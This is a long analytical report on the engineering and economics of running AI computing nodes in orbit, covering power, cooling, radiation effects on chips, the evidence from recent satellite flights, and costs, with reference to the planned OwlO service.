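Defense customers may be the most willing to pay, and Axiom Space put national security first among the customers for its two nodes. But there is very little public evidence of measured benefits, perhaps because armed forces rarely publish such results. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) proposes a small satellite that would recognize aircraft and send down their coordinates, the time and the model's confidence. It would send a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes of images, and make a decision in fractions of a second instead of hours or days. These figures describe a design, and the decision time doesn't include getting the message to someone who can use it.

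The closest thing to a measured result again comes from CogniSAT-6. Off Dakar, in Senegal, it matched 8 of 10 confirmed pairs of ships in images taken eight days apart, along with one "dark" ship, which was not broadcasting its identity. The method pairs ships by size and by position to within a kilometer, so the satellite found a ship that had stayed where it was, although Castro Traba and colleagues present this as tracking. Following a moving dark ship would take more frequent images and a way to recognize the ship by its appearance, which the team plans to add.

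In all these flights, from CogniSAT-6 to SVOM and the sensors on Kepler's satellites, the sensor and the computer were on the same spacecraft. The flights are good evidence that a computer in orbit can turn a large image into a small and timely message, but they did not test sending raw data from a customer's satellite to a separate node, which is the part of the job that would set OwlO apart. Sending the data is worthwhile when a model is too large for the satellite that took the picture, or when a job needs data from several satellites at once. Ship detection, at least at the level of CogniSAT-6, evidently requires neither a model that large nor data from several satellites.

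### What is lost when a satellite discards raw data

If a satellite sends down only an alert and deletes the image, everything else the image showed is lost. An image taken to count ships in a port, for example, may also show an oil slick or a damaged pier. Nor can anyone run a better model on the deleted image a few years later, or use it to train one. For slow changes such as coastal erosion, the value lies mostly in having decades of comparable images. ESA expects to hold 500 petabytes, or half an exabyte, of Earth observation data by 2035, according to *European Space Agency signs up CGI and OVHcloud to build storage* (Cawley, 2026). OwlO refers to the cost of sending down exabytes, so it is either counting a great deal of data that nobody collects or keeps today or using the word loosely.

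Deleting data also makes mistakes harder to find. The CogniSAT-6 team could explain the failure at Port Said because it could compare the images with the ships' own signals. If the team had only had a list of ships, it could have mistaken a pointing error for a busy day in port. A user who gets a false alarm can send a patrol boat to check, but if the model misses a ship and the image is deleted, no record of the ship remains. A prosecutor in an illegal fishing or arson case will probably also want the image as evidence, along with the model's conclusion.

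ESA Φ-lab (2025), the European Space Agency's innovation lab, nonetheless lists deleting irrelevant data among the benefits of AI-eXpress, a commercial constellation that runs AI models on its satellites. Deletion is sensible for pictures of solid cloud, but it is riskier when a model decides what is irrelevant, because nobody can check a wrongly deleted image to discover the model's mistake.

A node could lose less data by sending the alert at once and the full image later, when a link is free. It could also add to the alert a small cut-out of the image around each ship. For the 142 ships off Khor Fakkan, color cut-outs of 100 by 100 pixels would come to about 4 megabytes, which even a slow downlink can carry in a few seconds. A random sample of full images would let people on the ground measure how often the model is wrong. *Deep Tech to Space* suggests storing raw data in orbit for later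 use and separating data with lasting value from data that soon become obsolete. But at 5 terabytes a day, ten days of images from one satellite would fill 50 terabytes of storage, and a node would have several customers. Before they sign, customers would need to know how long OwlO keeps their data and who decides what to delete.

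## How would a 10-kilowatt computer be powered and cooled in orbit?

OwlO has published no design for its nodes, so outsiders can only estimate their size from textbook physics. In constant sunlight, generating 10 kilowatts takes roughly 30 square meters of solar panels. Radiating that power away as heat takes about 24 square meters of surface under ideal conditions. Neither area is unusual for a satellite, but both grow by half or more when the estimate includes time in the Earth's shadow and the heat the satellite absorbs from its surroundings.

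### The solar array

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Good satellite solar cells turn about 30% of it into electricity, or about 408 watts. Gaps between the cells, high temperatures and imperfect pointing reduce this, and *Orbital Data Centers* uses a round 300 watts per square meter for the whole array. At that rate, a 10-kilowatt computer needs about 33 square meters of solar array, about the area of two parking spaces.

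The array also has to deliver enough power at the end of its life. *Orbital Data Centers* assumes that wiring and conversion lose 8% of the power, and that the cells lose 15% of their output as they age. These losses increase the required area to 43 square meters. It is still unclear whether OwlO's 10 kilowatts covers only the computers. If it does, the paper's 25% allowance for pumps, pointing, propulsion and communications would increase the area to about 53 square meters.

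Estimates in other papers differ mainly because they assume different cells. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) assumes 400 watts per square meter, so a node would need only 25 square meters. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's satellite project, assumes cheaper cells when estimating the power of existing satellites. Its figures come to about 270 watts per square meter, or 37 square meters for a node. Cells also lose efficiency as they heat up. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) projects that the type of cell on the space station's newest arrays would fall from 31% efficiency to 27% at 87°C.

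### Batteries and the choice of orbit

A satellite at 550 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and can spend 35.6 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow, according to *Orbital Data Centers*. A node working at full power would draw 5.9 kilowatt-hours from its batteries in that time, then have about an hour of sunlight to recharge them while also running its computers. If the batteries return 90% of the energy put into them, the solar array has to supply 16.6 kilowatts instead of 10, and its area grows from 33 to 55 square meters before any allowance for aging.

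The batteries need to hold much more than 5.9 kilowatt-hours, because deep discharges wear them out and their capacity fades. If operators use 80% of the capacity, and a fifth of it has faded by the end of the mission, the node needs batteries that hold 9.3 kilowatt-hours when new. These would weigh between 35 and 62 kg at the energy densities the paper gives. Using only 30% would require about 25 kilowatt-hours, weighing 93 to 165 kg. The lower limit may be sensible, since the batteries would discharge each time the satellite entered Earth's shadow, 15 times a day or about 5,500 times a year.

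*Unseen Cost of Space Computing* (2026) warns that computing in the shadow speeds up this wear. A node could save its less urgent jobs for sunlight. When it is in shadow, most customer satellites within range are also over the night side of the Earth, where ordinary cameras have little to photograph. But radar and heat-sensing satellites work at night, and some of the most urgent jobs, such as spotting fires, would come from them.

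A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit spends little time in Earth's shadow. The orbit follows the line between day and night, and its plane turns once a year to keep the Sun to one side of the satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues chose it for Google's design to get nearly continuous power. *Orbital Data Centers* estimates that a satellite in such an orbit at 600 km spends almost no time in eclipse, and Gaalema and colleagues assume sunlight all year at 1,000 km.

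Both are somewhat optimistic, because the tilt of the Earth's axis moves the Sun away from its ideal position for part of the year. By *Orbital Data Centers*' own eclipse formula, a satellite at 600 km would pass through shadow on every orbit for roughly three months around one solstice, for up to about 20 minutes at a time. The shadows would disappear only above about 1,400 km. A node at 600 km would still need a battery a little over half the size of the one for an ordinary orbit, or would have to do less computing in those months. With an array sized for constant sunlight, it could average only about 7.7 kilowatts at the worst point.

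The dawn-dusk orbit that is best for OwlO's power supply would suit radar customers far better than camera customers. A satellite in that orbit passes over most places at around six in the morning or evening, when shadows are long and the light is poor for photographs. Many camera satellites therefore fly in mid-morning orbits, including Europe's Sentinel-2, which crosses the equator at about 10:30 local time. The two orbital planes are about 67 degrees apart, not far from the right angle at which a customer would have one of ten nodes in range only about a quarter of the time. Radar satellites don't need daylight, and Europe's Sentinel-1 already flies a dawn-dusk orbit.

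### Why a vacuum does not cool a computer

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a computer. A satellite in orbit is surrounded by vacuum and can lose heat only as infrared radiation. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so a 10-kilowatt node has to radiate about 10 kilowatts for as long as it runs.

The amount a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

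P is the power radiated, in watts. ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, which is about 0.9 for a good coating. σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the surface area in square meters, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 413 watts per square meter. A one-sided radiator would therefore need an area of about 24 square meters to shed 10 kilowatts of heat. If both faces have a clear view of space, a panel of about 12 square meters is enough.

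The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. But a radiator also absorbs heat. A white panel facing the Sun that absorbed a fifth of the sunlight would take in 272 watts per square meter, two thirds of what it gives off at 300 kelvin. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun or put them in the shade. Heat from the Earth, which reflects sunlight and gives off infrared radiation, is harder to avoid. For its main example, *Orbital Data Centers* assumes that the radiator absorbs 150 watts per square meter and that obstructions reduce what it gives off by 15%. The table applies these assumptions to a 10-kilowatt node.

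| Radiator temperature | Surroundings | Net heat lost per square meter | One-sided panel | Two-sided panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | Empty, cold space | 413 W | 24 m² | 12 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | Empty, cold space | 766 W | 13 m² | 6.5 m² |
| 300 K (27°C) | Absorbed heat and obstructions | 201 W | 50 m² | 25 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | Absorbed heat and obstructions | 501 W | 20 m² | 10 m² |

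Absorbed heat and obstructions double the size of the cool radiator but enlarge the hot one by only about half, so running hot has a larger advantage than it would under the law alone. But 150 watts may be too high for a well-shaded panel. Gaalema and colleagues calculate, under nearly ideal assumptions, that the Earth adds only 34 watts per square meter to the back of a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km.

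The published estimates of how much heat a radiator can shed differ by a factor of ten.

| Source | Temperature | Heat lost per square meter | Area for 10 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Berkel | 97°C | 1,063 W | 9 m², counting both faces |
| *Orbital Data Centers* | 77°C | 501 W | 20 m² |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 20–30°C | 370 W | 27 m² |
| *Tether-Based Architecture* | Electronics at about 80°C | 333 W | 30 m² of panel |
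| Mugdho and colleagues | 85°C | 100 W | 100 m² |

Most of the gap comes from simplifications. Van Berkel ignores emissivity, absorbed heat and the temperature drop between chip and radiator, all of which would make the radiator larger. At the other end of the range, Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026), in *Space-CIM*, call their 100 watts conservative, and it is about an eighth of what the law gives at 85°C with an emissivity of 0.9. The fourth row comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), whose preliminary design sheds 2 kilowatts from a 5 kg panel measuring 2 by 3 meters. For OwlO's node, 20 to 50 square meters of radiating surface is a reasonable guess. Panels that radiate from both sides could provide that surface with half the panel area.

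Some authors present cooling as an advantage of orbit. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that cooling uses 58% of the energy consumed by data centers on Earth, and predicts that radiators would save much of it. That estimate is far too high for efficient modern centers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that American data centers suited to AI draw 1.09 to 1.4 times the power of their computers, so cooling and all other overheads together take at most 29% of the total.

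### From the chip to the radiator

Before the radiator can release a chip's heat into space, the cooling system has to spread that heat over a much larger surface. Mugdho and colleagues model an Nvidia A100, a data center chip from 2020 that draws 400 watts with its memory. Ten kilowatts would run 25 A100s, or five of Nvidia's newer 1,800-watt Rubin chips, if nothing else on the satellite needed power. The A100's core produces up to 320 watts in less than 10 square centimeters, which is about 800 times as much heat per unit of area as a radiator at 300 kelvin can shed.

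The heat first crosses the chip's packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. A pump can then push the liquid through pipes to the radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture* proposes such a loop using water, with thin aluminum tubes and graphite fins in the radiator panels. The alternative is a heat pipe, a sealed tube in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cold end, and returns through a wick. A heat pipe has no moving parts, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer such passive methods for their reliability. However, *Heat* (2025) describes passive methods as relatively weak and impossible to adjust after launch if conditions differ from the design.

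Each stage needs a temperature difference to move heat, so the chip is always hotter than the radiator. Mugdho and colleagues set safe limits of 95°C for the A100's core and 85°C for its memory. With the radiator at 77°C, the temperature can rise by only 18 degrees across all the stages between the radiator and the core, and by only 8 degrees between the radiator and the memory.

A larger flow of coolant warms less while carrying the same heat, but it takes more power to pump. To carry 10 kilowatts of heat while warming by 10 degrees, water has to flow at about 14 liters a minute. A pump of modest efficiency working against one atmosphere of pressure would need about 80 watts. Limiting the warming to 5 degrees doubles the flow and roughly quadruples the pressure the pump has to overcome, so the pump would need about eight times the power, which is more than 600 watts, or 6% of the node's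 supply.

Chips also use more energy when they run hot. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin-type chip uses 0.204 joules per token (a word or piece of a word) with coolant at 35°C and 0.274 joules at 60°C, because hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. A radiator at 60°C gives off 37% more heat per square meter than one at 35°C, but the chip would produce 34% more heat for the same work. If the radiator is as warm as the coolant, it would need to be about the same size at either temperature, ignoring the heat it absorbs, while the solar array would have to be a third larger at 60°C. The estimates extrapolate from one published operating point, so OwlO would have to measure the effect on its own chips before choosing a temperature.

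A radiator with enough total capacity can still leave part of a chip too hot. When Mugdho and colleagues simulated an A100 with 200 watts of cooling, the core overheated even at 195 watts. To stay within safe limits, it had to run at less than half its normal clock speed. They propose chips that calculate inside the memory, which spread the heat more evenly in simulations. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) suggests that software should track which jobs heat which parts of the hardware, and schedule them based on the current temperature and the cooling expected later in the orbit.

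Cooling hardware can also break. A tiny meteoroid or piece of debris can puncture a coolant tube, and joints are strained by cooling and warming each time the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. If a pump stops, 10 kilowatts would heat 100 kg of aluminum by nearly 7 degrees a minute, leaving only minutes to shut down the computers. If a node is idle, water can freeze in its pipes. *Tether-Based Architecture* relies on the constant sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit to prevent this. *Heat* proposes running jobs on the processor to keep a satellite warm, which might also help a node that has little paid work.

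### What satellites of this power already do

Satellites already produce 10 kilowatts or more. Large geostationary communications satellites, which fly at about 36,000 km, have run on 10 to 20 kilowatts since about 2000, and OwlO's partner Thales Alenia Space builds satellites of this class. SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini internet satellite is smaller, at 575 kg, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that it produces 28 kilowatts, and van Berkel estimates 40. SpaceX has not published the figure, and both estimates are based on the size of the satellite's solar panels.

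The lower estimate is probably closer, judging by the size of the radiators. Van Berkel calculates that 40 kilowatts would require 19 square meters of two-sided radiator at 97°C, but the radiators in photographs look two to three times smaller to him. He suggests that less efficient cells and battery charging may partly explain the difference. A 28-kilowatt array that must also charge batteries for a 35-minute shadow can support only about 17 kilowatts continuously. That much heat would need 8 square meters of radiator, well within the range van Berkel describes. A v2 mini therefore probably handles more power than an OwlO node would, and SpaceX has launched thousands of v2 minis.

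A communications satellite is still easier to cool than an orbital computer. It sends part of its power away as radio waves, and its amplifiers can be spread across large panels. A geostationary satellite also passes through the Earth's shadow on only about 90 days a year, so its batteries go through far fewer cycles. OwlO would have to cool a few very hot commercial chips, protect them from radiation, and keep them running through thousands of passes through the Earth's shadow each year. The parts of such a system are well known, but engineers have much less experience running them together at this power for years.

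The International Space Station pumps liquid ammonia through external loops to remove far more heat than an OwlO node would produce. When an ammonia pump failed in 2010, the station lost half of its external cooling, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. A node has no crew to make repairs, so it needs either a spare pump or a cooling system that works without pumps.

### Why a megawatt is harder

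A megawatt computer needs 100 times the solar array and radiator area of a 10-kilowatt one. *Orbital Data Centers* gives 5,640 square meters of solar array and 2,500 of radiator for a megawatt of computing, together a little more than a soccer field. Large satellites also differ from small ones in ways other than area.

But the larger a satellite is, the smaller the share of its heat that its own walls can radiate. A cube with 2-meter sides has 24 square meters of surface, as much as a 10-kilowatt node needs in the ideal case, although the Sun heats some of the walls and equipment covers others. A cube with 100 times the volume has only about 520 square meters, while a megawatt node needs 2,400 at the same temperature. The rest must come from large panels that unfold in orbit, and the coolant has to travel much farther to reach them. Carrying a megawatt of heat would take about 24 kg of water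 per second if the water warmed by 10 degrees.

Larger radiators are also more likely to be punctured. If a 10-kilowatt radiator had a 99% chance of getting through its mission without a puncture, one 100 times larger would have only a 37% chance. Designers would have to divide the larger radiator into sections and add valves to close off leaks, which would add weight. *Space Data Centers*, a white paper from the consultancy Novaspace (Filotico, Puteaux and colleagues, 2026), rates cooling as the least mature of the main satellite technologies that orbital data centers need.

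Weight helps set the launch price, and estimates of it differ almost as widely as those of radiator performance. Filotico and colleagues assume 1.5 tons for a 100-kilowatt satellite, whereas *Orbital Data Centers* implies 3.4 to 5.9 tons for the same computing power. A later paper by the same author, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), gives 5 to 7.5 tons per 100 kilowatts for a cluster designed for repair by robots. The lower figures generally depend on equipment that nobody has flown.

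Gaalema and colleagues give the lowest estimate, under a ton for 100 kilowatts, because their design eliminates the long coolant lines. Their satellite consists of thousands of panels 1.7 meters square, each with solar cells on the front, a 1-kilowatt computer in the middle and a radiator on the back. A vapor chamber, essentially a flat heat pipe, spreads the heat across each panel, so the heat never travels much more than a meter. The arrangement works because a square meter of solar cells produces about as much power as a square meter of radiator can shed near room temperature. Ten panels, totaling 29 square meters, would match the power of an OwlO node. But the design needs a dawn-dusk orbit and custom versions of nearly every component.

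OwlO could also avoid the longest coolant lines and largest radiators by launching more small satellites. Turyshev divides a megawatt among ten 100-kilowatt satellites, with an eleventh in reserve. OwlO would need 100 satellites of 10 kilowatts each, and every one would carry its own propulsion, pointing system and laser terminals. *Orbital Data Centers* identifies this repeated equipment as the main weight penalty of small satellites. But if a cooling loop failed, OwlO would lose 1% of its capacity instead of all of it.

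## Do AI chips work reliably in orbit?

AI chips work in orbit. Satellites have used them to run language models, train a very small one and pick out ships in photographs. But these were short demonstrations or ran on low-power computers. Nobody is publicly known to have run AI chips in orbit at anything near the 10 kilowatts OwlO plans, even for a day. The best evidence that such chips could last for years comes from particle-beam tests in California.

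### How radiation harms a chip

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect computers on the ground from most space radiation. A satellite in low Earth orbit flies above the atmosphere and through protons trapped in the magnetic field. Much of its exposure comes over the South Atlantic, where the trapped protons reach closest to the ground.

Some of the harm comes from single particles. A fast proton or heavier atomic nucleus that crosses a transistor leaves a trail of electric charge, which can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit number format common on AI chips, a flip in the last bit turns 0.5 into 0.504, which hardly affects a model. A flip in the first bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. If the particle hits the circuits that control the chip, the computer may crash. A particle can also cause a latch-up,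 a short circuit inside the chip that lasts until the power goes off and can burn the chip out.

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the chip produces a wrong result without any error message. A customer could receive a false alert, or no alert, and never learn why.

Radiation also damages chips gradually, by leaving charge trapped in their insulating layers. Over the years, this charge changes the voltages at which the transistors switch, and the chip leaks more current, slows down and eventually fails. Engineers measure the total absorbed dose of radiation in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy per kilogram of material.

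### The defenses and what they cost

Shielding works better against the total radiation dose than against single particles. For Google's design, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter. An aluminum box with 10 mm walls and 50 cm sides would weigh about 40 kg, although the satellite's own structure would provide part of the protection. Adding more aluminum helps less and less. The protons in Google's beam tests could cross 18 mm of aluminum, and some nuclei from outside the solar system can cross far more.

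Another defense is to use the expensive, older radiation-hardened chips that Edge avoids. Van Berkel says Starlink satellites carry hardened versions of two commercial chips, but rules out hardening for affordable AI computing.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends choosing between hardened and commercial chips separately for each function of the satellite. For example, a small hardened computer could cut the power to any chip that draws too much current and restart any that hangs, while commercial chips run the AI models. The commercial chips would rely on a combination of cheaper defenses.

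| Defense | What it protects against | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits in memory | About an eighth more memory |
| Scrubbing (regularly rereading and correcting the memory) | Flipped bits that accumulate | A little time and power |
| Running a job twice and comparing | Silent errors, which it detects | Half the capacity |
| Running a job three times and voting | Silent errors, which it corrects | Two thirds of the capacity |
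| Saving progress and restarting | Crashes | Storage, and the work since the last save |
| Automatic power cut-off | Latch-up | Extra circuits and a restart |
| Spare chips | Permanent failures | Extra weight and a higher purchase price |

If a 10-kilowatt node ran every job three times, it would do as much useful work as a 3.3-kilowatt node running each job once. OwlO could save capacity by repeating only the most important jobs. It could also rerun a ship-detection model only when the first run would trigger an alert, which would catch false alarms but not ships that a corrupted run had missed.

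An error in the middle of a calculation spoils one answer, but an error in a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its answers, can affect every answer until the computer reloads the model. *AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests that software should scrub memory (find and correct errors in it) and save progress more often in the parts of the orbit where the risk is higher.

### Google's beam tests

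Google tested its AI chips on the ground before launching any. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of these chips, a Trillium TPU, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and also tested the AMD-based server that sends it work. While protons hit the chip, it ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots.

The team estimated that a shielded chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. In testing, the chip's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory next to the processor, first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried and the equivalent of a century in that orbit.

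Errors from single particles were more common. The last column of the table shows the team's results converted to the expected rate in orbit for hardware that runs all the time.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Expected rate at 150 rad a year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | about 17 rad | 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | about 44 rad | 3 a year per chip |
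| Server crash from a fault in its memory | 400 rad | one every 2.7 years |
| Server crash from a fault in its processor | 450 rad | one every 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip itself | about 5,000 rad | one every 33 years |

For inference, these rates are low. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that radiation would corrupt about one answer in 3 million from a chip that gives one answer per second. In the CogniSAT-6 tests, up to a fifth of the ship pairings could be wrong even when the method worked well. Radiation would therefore add almost no errors to those a ship-detection customer already has to accept.

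Training is more vulnerable than inference because an error can affect everything the model learns afterward. At the rate in the table, a month of training on 100 chips would include about 70 silent errors. The team says the effect on training needs more study. The risk to training matters little to OwlO because its planned uses are mostly inference.

A 10-kilowatt node might hold about 25 chips. If they were as sensitive to radiation as Google's, the node would have a silent error about every 40 hours and an uncorrectable memory error about every four days. Automatic restarts could handle the memory errors, and OwlO could repeat its most important jobs to catch the silent errors.

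The beam tests have limits, however. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad per minute, so a five-year dose took between 45 seconds and about six hours. Tests this short can't show how solder joints and connectors age over thousands of heating and cooling cycles. The beam also consisted of protons, while the radiation in orbit includes heavier nuclei, which are more likely to cause a destructive latch-up. Only one chip received the highest dose.

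The Trillium results do not automatically apply to other chips. Chips became less sensitive to single particles as transistors shrank, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation. The newest chips could therefore do worse than Trillium. Edge Aerospace would need to run beam tests on the chips it chooses for OwlO's nodes.

### The flights so far

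China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics by the research group Forethought, describes the 12 as operational a year later and reports that the constellation has run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. This is a promising sign that a group of computing satellites can keep working in orbit. But the study gives no power levels, running times or failure rates, so it is hard to say how much work the computers have done.

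Starcloud-1 followed in November 2025, carrying an Nvidia H100, a data center chip that draws 350 to 700 watts at full power, depending on the version. The satellite weighs about 60 kg and is roughly the size of a small fridge, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* reported that the satellite's main purpose was to test whether such a powerful chip could work reliably in orbit.

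Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite ran Gemma and became the first spacecraft to train a language model. Gemma, which Starcloud described as a version of Google's Gemini, is a smaller relative of it that anyone can download. The model trained in orbit was nanoGPT, a compact model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote largely for teaching. Starcloud's account includes no running times, error counts or uptime. It shows that an H100 survived the launch and still worked some weeks later, which was not certain beforehand, but not whether it would be reliable over the long term.

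Axiom's two nodes reached orbit on Kepler's relay satellites in January 2026. They are the closest thing yet to OwlO's planned service, because other spacecraft can reach them by laser. Axiom and Kepler don't appear to have published the nodes' power, running time or error rates. OroraTech's fire-detection service on Kepler's satellites could provide early evidence of whether a customer will keep using a shared computer in orbit.

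Edge's March 2026 demonstration on SpaceX's Transporter-16 mission is the most relevant flight for OwlO because it tested hardware from OwlO's supplier. But Edge has not made detailed results widely available, and the flight couldn't have tested OwlO's multi-kilowatt computers, which are still in development.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has run Gemma 3 on Loft Orbital's YAM-9 satellite, where it analyzed images from the satellite's sensor. AInauten's *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large Language Model in Orbit* calls this the first time a model that handles both images and text has done so in orbit. The task resembles the work OwlO wants to do, though here too the satellite processed its own images.

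The newest flight is Google's Suncatcher prototype, which Google built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, as Rojas reported. After the October launch and about three weeks of checks, engineers sent a prompt during a pass over a ground station. Gemma 4 answered with a haiku, which the satellite sent down while flying over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the haiku the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit".

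*Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite generates no more than 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. *Pings in space* (Information Age, 2026) instead reports that the satellite pauses every 15 minutes to let its radiators shed heat. Both limits may apply. Even at a full kilowatt, a 20-minute run would use only as much energy as an OwlO node would use in two minutes.

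Google has only just started testing how heat and radiation affect its chips in orbit, so Information Age greatly overstates the progress when it also writes that Google has "confirmed the viability" of large AI data centers in space. At the error rate from the beam tests, a silent error would occur about once in 3,000 runs of 20 minutes each, so a few successful prompts are almost no evidence of reliability. The prototype also flies at about 800 km, where radiation is generally higher than at the 650 km in Google's design. If the chips work reliably, Google plans to launch two linked satellites with more power in 2027.

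### How much evidence would be enough?

These flights show that commercial AI chips can survive a launch and run useful models in orbit, but OwlO needs much more. The table compares its needs with the best public figures from the flights. The 25 chips and the five-year life are assumptions, because OwlO has published neither number.

| | Best public figure from a flight | What an OwlO node would need |
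|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 1 kW, on Google's satellite | About 10 kW |
| Data center chips running at once | One, on Starcloud-1 and Google's satellite | About 25 |
| Length of one run on a data center chip | About 20 minutes, on Google's satellite | Days or weeks |
| Time in service | Almost two years, on the much smaller CogniSAT-6 | About five years |
| Yearly failure rate of the chips | None | Low enough for spare chips to cover |

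CogniSAT-6 has the best endurance record among the satellites with detailed results, and was still photographing ports in February 2026. But its small, low-power computer is much easier to cool than a rack of data center chips, so its record is weak evidence of how long a 10-kilowatt node would last.

Failure rates take a long time to measure. By a common statistical rule, if a group of devices runs for a total of T years without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/T per year with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 9% of chips fail each year, an operator would need about 33 chip-years without a failure. That would take 33 years with one H100 on a satellite, or 16 months with a 25-chip node.

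OwlO's first node could therefore produce better evidence on reliability than all the flights so far, if OwlO publishes the results. But the rule assumes that chips fail independently, and a broken pump could stop all 25 at once. A few nodes running for a year would therefore be more convincing than one node running for several years. If OwlO waited for that year of results before ordering the rest of the nodes, it would struggle to have more than ten in orbit by 2030.

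There is also little public evidence of paying users. Starcloud-1 was a demonstration, and Sacra expects Starcloud's first commercial satellite to be fully operational by 2027.

### Why the lack of repair matters

Chips also fail in data centers on Earth, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that technicians there replace failed TPUs by hand, simply and cheaply. A chip that fails in orbit stays out of service, and the solar panels and radiators for it may go unused.

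Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9% of its computing capacity a year to dead chips, latch-up and mechanical faults. At that rate, a 10-kilowatt node would have 6.2 kilowatts of working chips, or 62%, left after five years. Forethought estimates that making up for such losses would take about 40% more launches and non-chip hardware over the five years. Nobody has measured the failure rate in orbit, and Forethought warns that it could be higher or lower than assumed.

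Spare chips would probably be a better solution for OwlO. A node that launched with 40 chips and ran 25 at a time would still have about 25 working after five years, even if the idle ones failed just as often. It would need no larger a solar array or radiator than a node with only 25 chips. Spares make less sense on a much larger scale. In Forethought's middle scenario for a gigawatt in orbit, computing hardware makes up almost three quarters of the total cost, so 60% more chips would be very expensive.

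Spare chips don't help if something they all depend on fails, such as the pump, the power supply or the laser terminal. A node needs backups for these parts as well, or OwlO must accept that it will sometimes lose a whole satellite. A server crash is less serious, as long as another computer on board can restart the server.

Google's team and Forethought both assume that satellites last five years. If OwlO's nodes also lasted five years, the company would have to launch two a year just to keep ten in service. The first replacements would be due around 2035, when OwlO expects tens of megawatts of demand.

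### When working chips become obsolete

A chip can also become outdated long before it fails. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so the design was more than three years old when Starcloud flew it. Satellite builders usually choose their hardware well before launch because they must test it for vibration, heat and radiation. Chips designed for space could shorten this delay. Nvidia announced one such product, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March 2026, according to Forethought.

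If new chips double the work they do per watt every two and a half years, a node at the end of its five-year life would do only a quarter as much work per watt as a new one. The owner of a data center on Earth can install new chips and keep the building, the power supply and the cooling system, but OwlO would have to launch a whole new satellite.

Old chips are less of a problem for jobs like ship detection, where the laser link probably limits a node more than its computing power does. OwlO could also upload better models to old hardware, as long as the models fit in memory. But a customer's imaging satellite launched in 2034 could carry chips four years newer than those on a node from 2030, and may be able to do some of the work that older satellites send to OwlO.

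## When would orbital computing be worth its cost?

OwlO asks customers to compare its price with the cost of sending exabytes of data to Earth, plus the loss when data aren't processed in time to be used. ServerNews gives no figure for either. The comparison is reasonable because cheap computing in Frankfurt is no use to a satellite operator whose images arrive too late. *StarMind* (2026), a paper on networks of computing satellites, similarly recommends judging them by the cost of delivering a valid piece of information rather than by peak computing power. *Orbital Data Centers* argues that work on data collected in space should be measured by its value to the mission, not against the cost of a building on the ground.

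But OwlO's nodes would also have to beat the alternatives, such as onboard computers and faster links to the ground. How cheaply they could do so depends first on the cost of running a computer in orbit.

### The cost of a kilowatt-hour

A 10-kilowatt node running nonstop for five years uses 438,000 kilowatt-hours (10 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 5 years). Dividing the launch bill by that number gives the launch cost of each kilowatt-hour that reaches the chips.

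The launch cost depends on the node's weight, which OwlO hasn't published. The estimates here assume 1,000 kg, or 100 kg per kilowatt. Figures from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues work out to about 21 kg per kilowatt for a Starlink v2 mini, 188 for a OneWeb internet satellite and 430 for an Iridium phone satellite, so 100 is well within the range of real satellites. It is higher than the 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt in *Orbital Data Centers* because small satellites carry more equipment per kilowatt. If the node weighed 500 kg, the launch costs below would halve.

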